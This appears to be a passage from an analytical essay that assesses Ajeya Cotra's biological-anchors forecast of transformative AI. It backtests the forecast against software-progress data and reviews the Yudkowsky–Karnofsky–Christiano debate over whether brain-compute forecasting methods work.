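In 2020 Cotra knew of two papers that had tried to measure the pace of algorithmic progress systematically. One of them, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), mostly covers tasks outside machine learning. Cotra didn't examine it in detail and relied on Christiano's view that its results were consistent with computation requirements halving every 13 to 36 months.

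Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020). They retrained six leading image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the network that had started the deep-learning boom in 2012. The best 2019 network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a halving about every 16 months. They also reported that commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved its running time every 13 months from 1996 to 2017 on fixed hardware, a total speedup of nearly 700,000-fold.

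Astral Codex Ten reprints Cotra's reasons for choosing a slower rate than either. Researchers can work directly on improving results on a simple benchmark, but nobody had trained a transformative model, so progress towards one would have to come from work on other tasks. A transformative model might also need advances on several problems at once, such as vision, language and movement. Cotra said she had done very little research on this part of her forecasting model and that there was "massive room for judgment".

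| What people measured | Period | Time to halve the computation | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, at the 1995 champion's level | 20 years from 1995 | 42 months | 1.2-fold |
| Grace's six domains, as Christiano read them | to 2013 | 13–36 months | 1.3- to 1.9-fold |
| Optimisation software | 1996–2017 | 13 months | 1.9-fold |
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
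| Cotra's assumption | from 2020 | 24–36 months | 1.3- to 1.4-fold |
| Leading AI models (Epoch AI) | 2020–2025 | 7.6 months | 3.0-fold |

Epoch AI's figure is the fastest rate in the table. Astral Codex Ten attributes the gap to the difficulty of the task. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on whether the task is easy, with the simple improvements already made, or hard. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, whereas improving the world's best models is hard and leaves much more room for progress.

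As with chess, progress looks slow when people measure it at a level that old software could already reach. Cotra had some warning, since Hernandez and Brown also found faster rates for some Transformers and game-playing systems. She still adjusted toward slower progress, reasoning that a transformative task was harder than a benchmark, but harder tasks turned out to see faster progress.

### The 2020 forecast after six years

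Researchers can check Cotra's inputs before transformative AI arrives. Tom Davidson updated her model in 2023 to include the effect of AI systems that speed up AI research, and his median moved ten years earlier, to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Astral Codex Ten reports Crox's results and finds that most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra's original model.

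Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. They left out the lengthening of training runs, and most of their remaining error was in software, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the roughly 30% they expected. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the forecast date moved to 2030.

Growing twelve orders of magnitude, from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to a requirement of 10^35, takes 21.6 years at the expected rate and 11.7 at the actual one. Starting from 2020, the requirement would be met in about 2042 at the expected rate and 2032 at the actual one. Correcting only the software rate raises annual growth from 3.6-fold to 8.3-fold and shortens the wait to 13 years, so software accounts for more than eight of the ten years' difference.

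This account gives 3.6-fold both as the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson assumed and as the growth in physical computation that Epoch AI measured. Both could be right. Assumed growth of 3.6-fold with software at 1.3-fold implies physical growth of 2.8-fold, and longer training runs could account for the difference between that and Epoch AI's figure. If one of the two is a mistake and Cotra and Davidson expected physical computation to grow 3.6-fold, their total would have been about 4.7-fold. The wait would then be 18 years and the error about six years instead of ten, with software still the main cause.

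In the simplified calculation for a 10^33 run, Cotra's middle rate gives 2040, Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time without her adjustment gives 2036, and a threefold gain each year gives 2030. Her decision to slow the rate therefore accounts for about four years of the software error, and the choice of an easy benchmark accounts for about six.

That split bears on a less charitable explanation. A comment at Astral Codex Ten suggests that social pressure may have largely settled the conclusion in advance, so that if Cotra had got software right, she would have adjusted some other input to keep a reasonable-sounding date. Yudkowsky had hinted at something similar when he called the software rate a tunable parameter. The adjustment was the one place where she openly used discretion, and it could have contributed at most about four years. The rest came from the published measurement she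 started from. Social pressure could still have influenced her choice of anchors and their weights, where she also had plenty of room.

Several people doubted the software estimate before Crox had data. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out in passing that it rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, who had two more years of evidence than Cotra, correctly predicted that software would improve faster than Cotra's report assumed. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

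In 2022 Astral Codex Ten tested Cotra's model by changing the weights, spending limit, economic growth, price trend and software rate all at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. The new software rate was much faster than Cotra's, with a halving every 18 months, but the new price and spending assumptions were slower. These changes offset each other, so the result hid how much the date depended on software.

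At the faster growth rate, the choice of anchor matters less. A tenfold error in the compute requirement shifts the forecast by slightly less than one year, compared with 1.8 years at the growth Cotra expected. Starting from GPT-3, if the growth continued, effective compute would pass the short-horizon figure of 10^30 FLOP (in 2020 terms) early in 2027 and the medium-horizon figure of 10^33 around the start of 2030. The short-horizon anchor, to which Cotra gave a fifth of her weight, can therefore be tested soon.

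Astral Codex Ten treats the corrected date of 2030 as a partial vindication because it matches current opinion, but current opinion could be wrong. Against the three stand-in dates of 2028, 2035 and 2050, the 2030 forecast is two years late, five years early and 20 years early, while the original 2052 forecast is 24, 17 and two years late. The original forecast would be closer if AI arrives after 2041. The software estimate was wrong regardless of when AI arrives.

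Yudkowsky's own view of software has a mixed record. He expected the GPT design to stop improving a little beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten finds that no change of the kind he predicted has occurred, and that the most notable break in the trend since 2020 came around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation on each answer. But his more specific warning held up. A threefold yearly gain is ninefold over two years, far more than the halving he said would be enough to upset the calculation, and it came from ordinary work within deep learning.

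### The same mistake in 1995 and 2010

The next table adds software improvement to the backtest runs. The first four rows use the plain anchors. The last two use the neural-network requirement, set at 10^36 FLOP in 1995 and 1.6 × 10^34 FLOP in 2010. Nobody could have calculated that requirement in either year. Each column assumes a different rate of software progress from the starting year.

| Run | Anchor and buyer | No gain | Halving every 2.5 years | Halving every 16 months | Threefold gain a year |
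|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Brain speed, $1,000 | 2032 | 2018 | 2012 | 2005 |
| 2010 | Brain speed, $1,000 | 2037 | 2027 | 2023 | 2018 |
| 1995 | Lifetime, largest machine | 2020 | 2010 | 2006 | 2002 |
| 2010 | Lifetime, largest machine | 2020 | 2016 | 2015 | 2013 |
| 1995 | Neural network, largest machine | 2089 | 2052 | 2038 | 2022 |
| 2010 | Neural network, largest machine | 2069 | 2047 | 2038 | 2027 |

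Suppose a forecaster in 1995 had known that year's neural-network requirement and assumed Cotra's software rate, but software actually improved threefold a year. The forecast would have been 2052 and the correct date 2022, an error of 30 years. The same forecast made in 2010 would have been off by about 20 years. Cotra's own error was about ten years because she started later and had a smaller gap to close.

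For the plain anchors, the mistake moves the date by only 3 to 13 years, and correcting it makes the forecasts worse. Every date in the top four rows of the last column has already passed. The brain-speed run with a $1,000 machine scored best in the backtest partly because it assumed that software would never improve. Even the slow rate of software progress from the chess experiments moves the 1995 version from 2032 to 2020. This was the run's third error, and it happened to improve the forecast.

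Nobody measured a threefold yearly gain in 1995, and the chess figures suggest that software for established tasks improved much more slowly then. The last column is therefore an upper limit for the early runs. A forecaster in 1995 or 2010 would have had to guess the rate of software progress, because the two papers on the subject that Cotra knew of appeared in 2013 and 2020. Depending on the guess, the forecast date from a single starting point varies by as much as 67 years in the table.

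## The objection that the method would have been confidently wrong, and the replies

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that brain-compute forecasts never work, and that anyone who had run one in the past would have got a confident, wrong date. The backtest supports the second claim for a forecaster who chose the brain-speed anchor and the largest machine. In 1980, that forecaster would have given only a 2% chance that human-level AI would still not exist at the end of 2026. A forecaster who didn't know which buyer would build the machine would have given a 16% chance, so the outcome would be surprising but would not refute the forecast.

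Karnofsky answered much of Yudkowsky's case in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Christiano and the independent researcher Carl Shulman answered other parts in the discussion under the dialogue. Yudkowsky's arguments are largely separate, and some hold up much better against the replies than others.

### Hardware is one factor out of three

Yudkowsky says that the date of AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AI requires at a given level of knowledge. Moravec could graph computing power, but nobody had a good way to graph knowledge, and people knew almost nothing about how the two relate. Ignorance of any one of the three is enough to make a predicted date unreliable.

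He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If the minimum were now 200 and the smartest people had an IQ of 190, the danger would arrive in 15 years. But nobody knows the current minimum, so even if the law were perfectly reliable, we could conclude only that the problem is getting worse, not when the danger will arrive. He thinks Moravec made the same mistake, devoting chapters of careful work to the retina and Moore's law because he could study them, even though they couldn't settle when AI would arrive.

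Shulman replied that computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour going into AI and its software has grown by only a few. If progress depends on both, the one that has grown more is likely to explain more of it. He would include compute, labour and time in a forecast and give compute the most attention. He also pointed out that some software progress comes from hardware progress, because researchers with more computing power can run more experiments and use methods that are useful only at a large scale.

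Vanessa Kosoy objected that slow growth in labour doesn't show that knowledge mattered little. If ten programmers work on a problem for forty years, their knowledge grows even though the amount of labour per year doesn't. Shulman accepted that when two series rise together, it isn't possible to tell from the trends alone which one contributed more. He relied instead on evidence that separates their effects, such as the chess experiments and the results of sudden changes in hardware. He thought this evidence tends to show that hardware contributed more than software.

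The figures since 2020 narrowly support Shulman. Astral Codex Ten reports that physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, so computation accounts for about 54% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. But much of the growth in computation came from bigger budgets. Computation per dollar, the part Moravec could graph, grew only about 1.5-fold a year and accounts for roughly a sixth of the total.

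The runs also support Yudkowsky's conclusion. The 1995 forecast for the speed of the largest machine was fairly good, two to nine years too late, but the arrival date based on it was at least 16 years too early.

His claim that nobody can graph knowledge has held up less well. Epoch AI now publishes a yearly rate of software progress. Using that rate was the largest of several corrections to Davidson's version of Cotra's model, which together moved its forecast 13 years earlier. But the measurement came too late for Cotra to use, and it covers improvements within deep learning. There is still no graph that somebody in 1995 could have used to predict when deep learning would arrive.

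### The brain also runs on 20 watts

In one argument, Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to electricity. The brain uses about 20 watts, which would imply that human-level AI should arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The first electronic computers drew thousands of times that much, so a forecaster who used watts as the anchor would have expected AI in the 1940s.

Yudkowsky argues that if matching the brain's use of a resource were a sound way to forecast AI, it should work for energy as well as for computation. Nobody forecasts AI by matching the brain's energy use, because we know that neurons use energy to pump ions and chips use it to switch transistors. We know much less about how a brain uses computation, or how the first human-level AI will. Yudkowsky thinks anyone who learned the details would find the two so different that they would drop the computation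 comparison too.

He also gives reasons to expect that a mind could need much less computation than a brain performs. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to use a huge number of slow parts at once, while a chip can perform billions of steps a second one after another. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not true in general, so some tasks that take a brain a lot of computation should take a chip much less. He adds that the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than the theoretical minimum, and that evolution has had much less time to refine general intelligence than to refine neurons.

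Karnofsky replied that he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if watts behaved the way computation does. Among other things, that would mean:

- AI systems got systematically better as they used more power.
- Their power use had only just come within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's.
- They were just starting to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition, which evolution probably worked on for a long time.
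- They had shown insect-like abilities at about the point where they used as much power as an insect.

There would also have to be no better measure than power. Computation is an obvious candidate, since the main reason to give a computer more power is to compute more. Karnofsky also thinks we have more reason to expect scientists to roughly match the brain's efficiency in using computation than in using power.

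Whether computation meets these conditions depends on the year. By 2020 AI systems were clearly getting better with more computation, and they have kept doing so. In 1988 chess programs improved on faster machines, but researchers had no general way to turn a bigger computer into a better system. The electricity argument was therefore a good criticism in 1988 of a forecast that assumed AI would come with the hardware, but it is a much weaker criticism of Cotra's. Karnofsky's condition about insects is the most doubtful, because robots lagged decades behind the hardware.

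The evidence so far also goes against using Yudkowsky's efficiency argument to predict an early date. Developers already use far more computation than Moravec thought a brain performs, and they haven't clearly produced human-level AI. Yudkowsky may still be right in principle, because he was talking about what builders could do if they really understood minds. Builders who don't yet understand minds that well will need more computation.

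### Corrections that arrive after the failure

The dialogue follows a series of forecasters who each fix the previous one's mistake and are sure that they are now counting the right quantity. Moravec counts the computation needed to run a brain. In about 2006 an anonymous writer on the internet says that Moravec should have counted the computation evolution used to design the brain. In 2020 Open Philanthropy counts the computation needed to train a brain-sized neural network.

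Yudkowsky thinks that a forecaster can make these corrections only after the field has changed. Moravec couldn't have known in 1988 that developers would spend millions of times as much computation on training a system as on running it. Yudkowsky also thinks the field will keep changing. Researchers look for the cheapest and fastest route to the next result, so if AI arrives in 2040, he expects them to reach it by a route that nobody could have described in 2020.

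Karnofsky concedes part of this. He says that if he or Cotra had talked to Moravec in 1990, they wouldn't have made an estimate like the 2020 one, because they didn't have enough information for it to make much sense. Karnofsky and Cotra would probably have named a later date than Moravec did, but only because they tend to be conservative about bold claims. His concession means nobody can fairly backtest the modern method from 1980 or 1995, and the steady dates near 2050 in the reconstructed runs aren't evidence for it.

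Karnofsky defends a weaker claim that doesn't depend on guessing the right method. Cotra's report estimates when somebody could afford one expensive route to transformative AI, training a very large model. If somebody finds a cheaper route first, transformative AI arrives sooner, so the report's estimate serves as a rough latest date. Karnofsky also thinks it is a mistake to be confident that a new paradigm will have taken over from deep learning by 2040. When he wrote, deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he suspects that paradigms changed more often before 2012 because AI was making less progress.

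For the largest machine in the 1995 run, the brain-speed anchor gives 2010, the lifetime anchor 2020, and the neural-network requirement 2089 if software stays fixed, so each correction makes the date later. The latest corrections, to the growth of computing power and above all of software efficiency, moved Davidson's date earlier, from 2043 to 2030. A forecaster in 1995 couldn't have allowed for unknown mistakes by adding a fixed number of years, because some mistakes made the date too early and others made it too late.

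Karnofsky's rough latest date depends on there being a way of building AI that would work. In 1980 and 1995 the only candidate was evolution, which had produced human intelligence once. Yudkowsky considers the total computation of evolution irrelevant because human designers work so differently. Karnofsky finds this hard to understand, since people can presumably use computation at least as intelligently as natural selection did.

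A commenter under Karnofsky's reply pointed out that, to be sure of repeating what evolution did, a programmer would have to simulate everything that mattered about animals and their surroundings, and nobody knows how much detail that takes. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP counts only nervous systems, so the evolution dates, which run from 2103 to 2138 for the largest machine, are less reliable as upper bounds than they look.

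### Fits found afterwards

Yudkowsky expects supporters of the method to say that it fits the past well. He compares them to somebody who claims a coin always lands heads on certain occasions, but chooses those occasions with some knowledge of how it landed. He followed AI through the years before deep learning and doesn't remember anybody predicting what AI in 2020 would look like.

The backtest gives the objection plenty of support. The 1980 run that hit 2035 exactly used two inputs from 2020. The runs with a $1,000 machine scored best because they assumed the wrong buyer, too little computation and no software progress, and these errors happened to cancel. Someone promoting the method could have published either result as a success.

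Forecasts published in advance don't depend on a trend chosen afterwards. Moravec's 1988 dates for hardware and Bostrom's from 1998 held up well. Cotra published her inputs in 2020, so Astral Codex Ten could compare them with six years of data. These are fair tests, but only of the inputs. Nobody has yet used the method to publish a date for human-level AI that has come true.

Critics can benefit from hindsight too. In the dialogue, the invented Open Philanthropy spokesman asks how Yudkowsky's own view would have done in 1988, since it seems to imply that engineers would find a design that needs less compute than the brain, and so AI would arrive before 2010. Yudkowsky admits that this has some force. As a young man he wanted people to aim for a Singularity in 2005, and he had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005" at a science fiction convention.

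He now says that the right answer at the time was "I don't know". We can't score that answer directly, but the constant-chance rule is a reasonable stand-in because it uses no information about computers. The rule beat the 1980 and 1995 runs for the largest machine on every measure, and lost to the runs for a $1,000 machine.

### Platt's law

Platt's law is Charles Platt's observation that forecasts always put AI thirty years away. Yudkowsky uses it against Cotra's report, whose median forecast was about thirty years after publication. He has an invented spokesman insist that the method would have pointed to about 2050 in any year, and replies that people will still be publishing brain-based estimates of thirty years when AI is two years away.

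Under the law, the typical predicted wait is about thirty years, whenever the prediction is made. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, tested this on a collection of past predictions from AI Impacts and found it "pretty much empirically validated", at least for a law that is half a joke. Karnofsky looked at the same data and disagreed. He thought a trend line through the points wouldn't be close to the law's line, and would give a wait of more than thirty years for a forecast made in 2020.

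Barnett then fitted the trend line by ordinary least squares and agreed that it didn't look good for the law. But least squares gives heavy weight to extreme values, and a few people had predicted very distant dates. When he left out every prediction of a date after 2100, the line came much closer to the law. He called that cut-off arbitrary, and noted that the median forecast was 25 years away.

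The cut-off affects forecasters from different years differently. Somebody writing in 1970 could predict a wait of up to 130 years and stay in the data, while somebody writing in 2010 could predict at most 90. Dropping the late dates therefore shortens the typical wait in recent forecasts more than in old ones. The median of 25 years also doesn't show whether the wait changed over time, since it would be the same if early forecasters had said ten years and later ones forty. Barnett's data support the loose claim that people usually say "a few decades", but they are weak evidence that the wait never changes.

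The runs let us separate the formula from the people who use it. With a fixed buyer and anchor, the formula breaks Platt's law. The brain-speed anchor with a $1,000 machine gives a wait of 51 years in 1980, 37 in 1995 and 27 in 2010. But a forecaster who could choose the buyer and the anchor could have got close to thirty years every time:

| Run | Combination that gives about thirty years | Date | Wait in years |
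|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Brain speed, $10 million | 2006 | 26 |
| 1995 | Lifetime, $10 million | 2023 | 28 |
| 2010 | Brain speed, $1,000 | 2037 | 27 |

A forecaster who felt that thirty years sounded about right would have found a defensible way to reach that number from any of the three starting years. This doesn't show that anybody did so, but it means the calculation does little to prevent it.

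Karnofsky denies that the report leads everyone to the same answer. His own median was 40 years away, but several people he knew had read the report and put theirs 15 years away or less. Later forecasts also count against the law. Between 2020 and 2022 Cotra's median moved from 2052 to 2040, so her expected wait fell from 32 years to 18. In 2025, Davidson's version of her model, run with Epoch AI's data, gave a date only five years away.

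Other forecasters have also stopped saying thirty years. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the AI researcher Ege Erdil has a median of 2040 for full automation, and that Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's date is only 14 years away, and even the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is 24 years away.

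Karnofsky also questions whether a forecast is suspicious just because it falls within the usual range. If AI arrives around the middle of this century, "a few decades" has been a sensible answer for the last few decades. For example, a thirty-year forecast made in 2020 would be exactly right if AI arrives in 2050. Platt's law, the observation that forecasters tend to put AI about thirty years away, is a good reason to check how a forecaster chose the inputs, but it can't show that the date is wrong.

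### Better than what?

Christiano, who said he had only skimmed the dialogue, argued more generally that anybody who claims a forecasting method has never worked should compare it with whatever people would have used instead. He thought forecasts like Cotra's had done well against the alternatives of their time, though he said evidence about other methods could easily change his mind. He considered the dialogue's subtitle, "The Trick That Never Works", misleading without such a comparison.

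Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He said that good forecasters often can't fully explain their methods, and that a critic can usefully point out that a method fails without supplying a complete replacement. Christiano accepted that somebody can prefer a different approach without being able to describe it precisely. He still thought that "never works" was a claim about a track record and needed track-record evidence to support it.

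Christiano is right about what a fair test requires, but the results don't clearly favour him. The runs for the largest machine with the brain-speed anchor lost to "thirty years" in every comparison, and the published forecasts won five comparisons, lost six and tied seven. The method looks better when compared with forecasts people actually made. Moravec's colleagues in the 1970s hoped to build AI on computers a million times slower than he thought necessary, and Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast of high-IQ machines by 2000. But nobody has scored a representative sample of the forecasts from those years, so the claim that the method would have done "relatively well" is still a guess.

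Christiano also said that Moravec's 1988 view was more reasonable than Yudkowsky's view ten years later. This can be checked with the table, which shows each predicted wait divided by the actual wait until each of the three stand-in arrival dates. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that is too early scores less.

| Forecast | Central date | If AI arrives in 2028 | If 2035 | If 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
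| Moravec 1988, as Yudkowsky reads it | 2010 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Moravec 1988, as Karnofsky reads it | 2015 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Moravec 1988, as Christiano reads it | 2020 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Moravec 1988, by page 70 of his book | 2038 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 0.81 |
| Yudkowsky 1999 | 2020 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Moravec wins on Christiano's reading, roughly ties on Karnofsky's, and loses on Yudkowsky's. The three mostly disagree about what Moravec predicted. His statement on page 70 that machines will surpass people within 50 years is the closest of these passages to a forecast of AI itself, and on that reading he wins easily.

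Karnofsky goes further than Christiano and calls Moravec's forecast impressive, even if it is read as predicting 2010 to 2020. He judges it by how well people can forecast a technology decades ahead when nobody has a plan for building it. He contrasts it with the ordinary attitude that AI is nowhere close and not worth thinking about.

Karnofsky's median in 2021 was about 2060, which is 72 years after 1988. If AI arrives then, Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 was too short by a factor of between 2.3 and 3.3. Someone who erred by the same factor in the other direction would have put AI 160 to 240 years away. On that date, Moravec did better than people who thought AI was impossible or many centuries off, but no better than someone who vaguely supposed it might come in the late 22nd century. If AI arrives in 2030 instead, his forecast was better than that of anyone who expected AI after about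 2070.

### Bounds and point estimates

Karnofsky's main reply is that Yudkowsky attacked a use of the report that Cotra didn't recommend. He quotes her saying that her model estimates when one particular route to transformative AI will be affordable. She expected its probabilities to be too high for the next few years, because developers would also need data, testing and regulatory approval, and somewhat too low in the long run, because cheaper routes may exist. On balance, she treated the result as a rough central estimate. Karnofsky emphasises its use as a soft upper bound, a date by which transformative AI will probably have arrived.

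The difference matters because a bound can be useful when a central estimate is not. A commenter under the dialogue thought the report was most valuable for people who assumed AI was a century or more away, because it showed them that even a very wasteful approach might become affordable sooner. The commenter thought it had much less to offer people who already expected AI within fifteen years. Karnofsky similarly doesn't think the report gives people a reason to abandon a forecast that AI will arrive soon if they hold it on other grounds.

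Yudkowsky replied that the bound assumes the expensive route will work at all. If the GPT design stalled short of human level, as he expected, the cost of scaling it up would be no guide to when AI will arrive. Karnofsky agreed that the exact GPT design probably wouldn't be enough, but he thought something fairly similar, with decades of further innovation, would be a strong contender. Developments since 2021 have favoured Karnofsky's view on this question, because AI systems built on the same basic design have kept improving.

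Money and computers may still not be enough. A commenter under *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argued that the real shortage might be training data and simulated environments. He thought language models were a lucky case, because people had already written an enormous amount of text. Another commenter replied that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend $1 billion to hire 2,000 professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to make whatever data it needed. The first answered that money can buy data for easy tasks, but that nobody knew what data the hard ones would require. The backtests leave out data, so they can't settle this disagreement.

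A forecast spread over a wide range of dates can still be overconfident. Yudkowsky makes this point through Humbali, an invented character who keeps telling him that uncertainty should push his forecast later, towards 2050. Yudkowsky asks about somebody whose median for AI is 50,000 years away. By Humbali's reasoning, this forecast should be very humble because it is spread over so many years, but it implies about 99% confidence that AI won't arrive in the next thousand years. Treating an upper bound as a median causes the same problem. A forecaster in 1980 who used the evolution date of 2138 as a median would have given AI a low chance of arriving in our lifetimes.

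The runs did passably as bounds, but the constant-chance rule gives ranges of similar width without using any biology, and its middle 80% from 1995 and 2010 also contains all three stand-in arrival dates. The brain calculation mainly adds the early end of the range, which would have been useful to someone expecting the singularity in 2005. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that nobody was calculating training compute in 1995.

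### Useless or too late?

Yudkowsky says that we can learn almost nothing from Cotra's calculation about when AI will arrive, but also that 2050 is too late. The invented spokesman asks how both can be true. If a huge neural network would work, the report's estimate is a ceiling on the compute needed, and AI will probably arrive earlier because people will find a method that needs less. If it wouldn't work, AI could need more compute than the report estimates, and there is no reason to call 2050 too late.

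Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this. He holds that the brain calculation is uninformative on its own terms, and he bases his view that AI will come before 2050 on his own model of the world instead. These positions are consistent, but they mean he can no longer use the report's weaknesses as evidence that its date is too late, and has to support the earlier date on other grounds.

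His general argument was that knowledge accumulates, so the least computation known to be enough to build a mind will fall over time. This argument works well against the evolution anchor, because evolution succeeded and people could reasonably expect to improve on it. It doesn't work against the brain-speed anchor. Moravec's figure was the computing power needed to run a brain, and nobody in 1988 knew how to build one with any amount of computing power, so accumulating knowledge gave no reason to expect AI before 2010. Cotra's neural-network figures lie between these cases. They describe a method that people already use, but nobody had shown that it would reach human level.

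Yudkowsky offers a version of the argument for people who insist on using biology. It has two anchors, the computation of all evolution and the computation of one brain. The computation people need to build AI starts near the evolution figure when they know almost nothing, and falls towards the brain figure as they learn. He estimates that deep learning had already reduced it by ten orders of magnitude. He warns that the speed of the fall is unpredictable, and doesn't use the idea himself.

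But the requirement has moved in the direction Yudkowsky said it would, and much faster than Open Philanthropy had assumed. If software has kept improving threefold a year since 2020, the requirement has fallen about 700-fold by now. At Cotra's middle rate, it would have fallen about fivefold.

Yudkowsky was less successful at predicting how human-level AI would arrive. In Astral Codex Ten's description, his case for a date before 2050 was that either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would have enough time to invent something better. He put more emphasis on the second possibility, but so far deep learning has improved faster than Cotra expected and no new paradigm has appeared. His conclusion still looks right at the moment because his argument covered both cases. If human-level AI doesn't arrive until 2050, Cotra's original median will have been much better than most of the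 forecasts that people now prefer.

Yudkowsky has since said that the dialogue looks clearly correct in retrospect, and that it had almost no influence on Open Philanthropy. He has a good case on the date if AI comes soon, but a weaker one against the method, because correcting a single input in Davidson's model, the rate of software progress, would have brought its forecast close to current opinion. This suggests that the method is informative, unless current opinion is also wrong.

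Christiano defended the method's record in 2021, but his recent forecasts go far beyond anything it gave. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows AI development. Two days earlier, Mowshowitz had presented Christiano's new predictions as a response to a METR report on AI progress. Christiano was reacting to what AI systems can now do, the kind of evidence Yudkowsky said would have to replace brain estimates, though Yudkowsky also warned that it might not come until the last two years.
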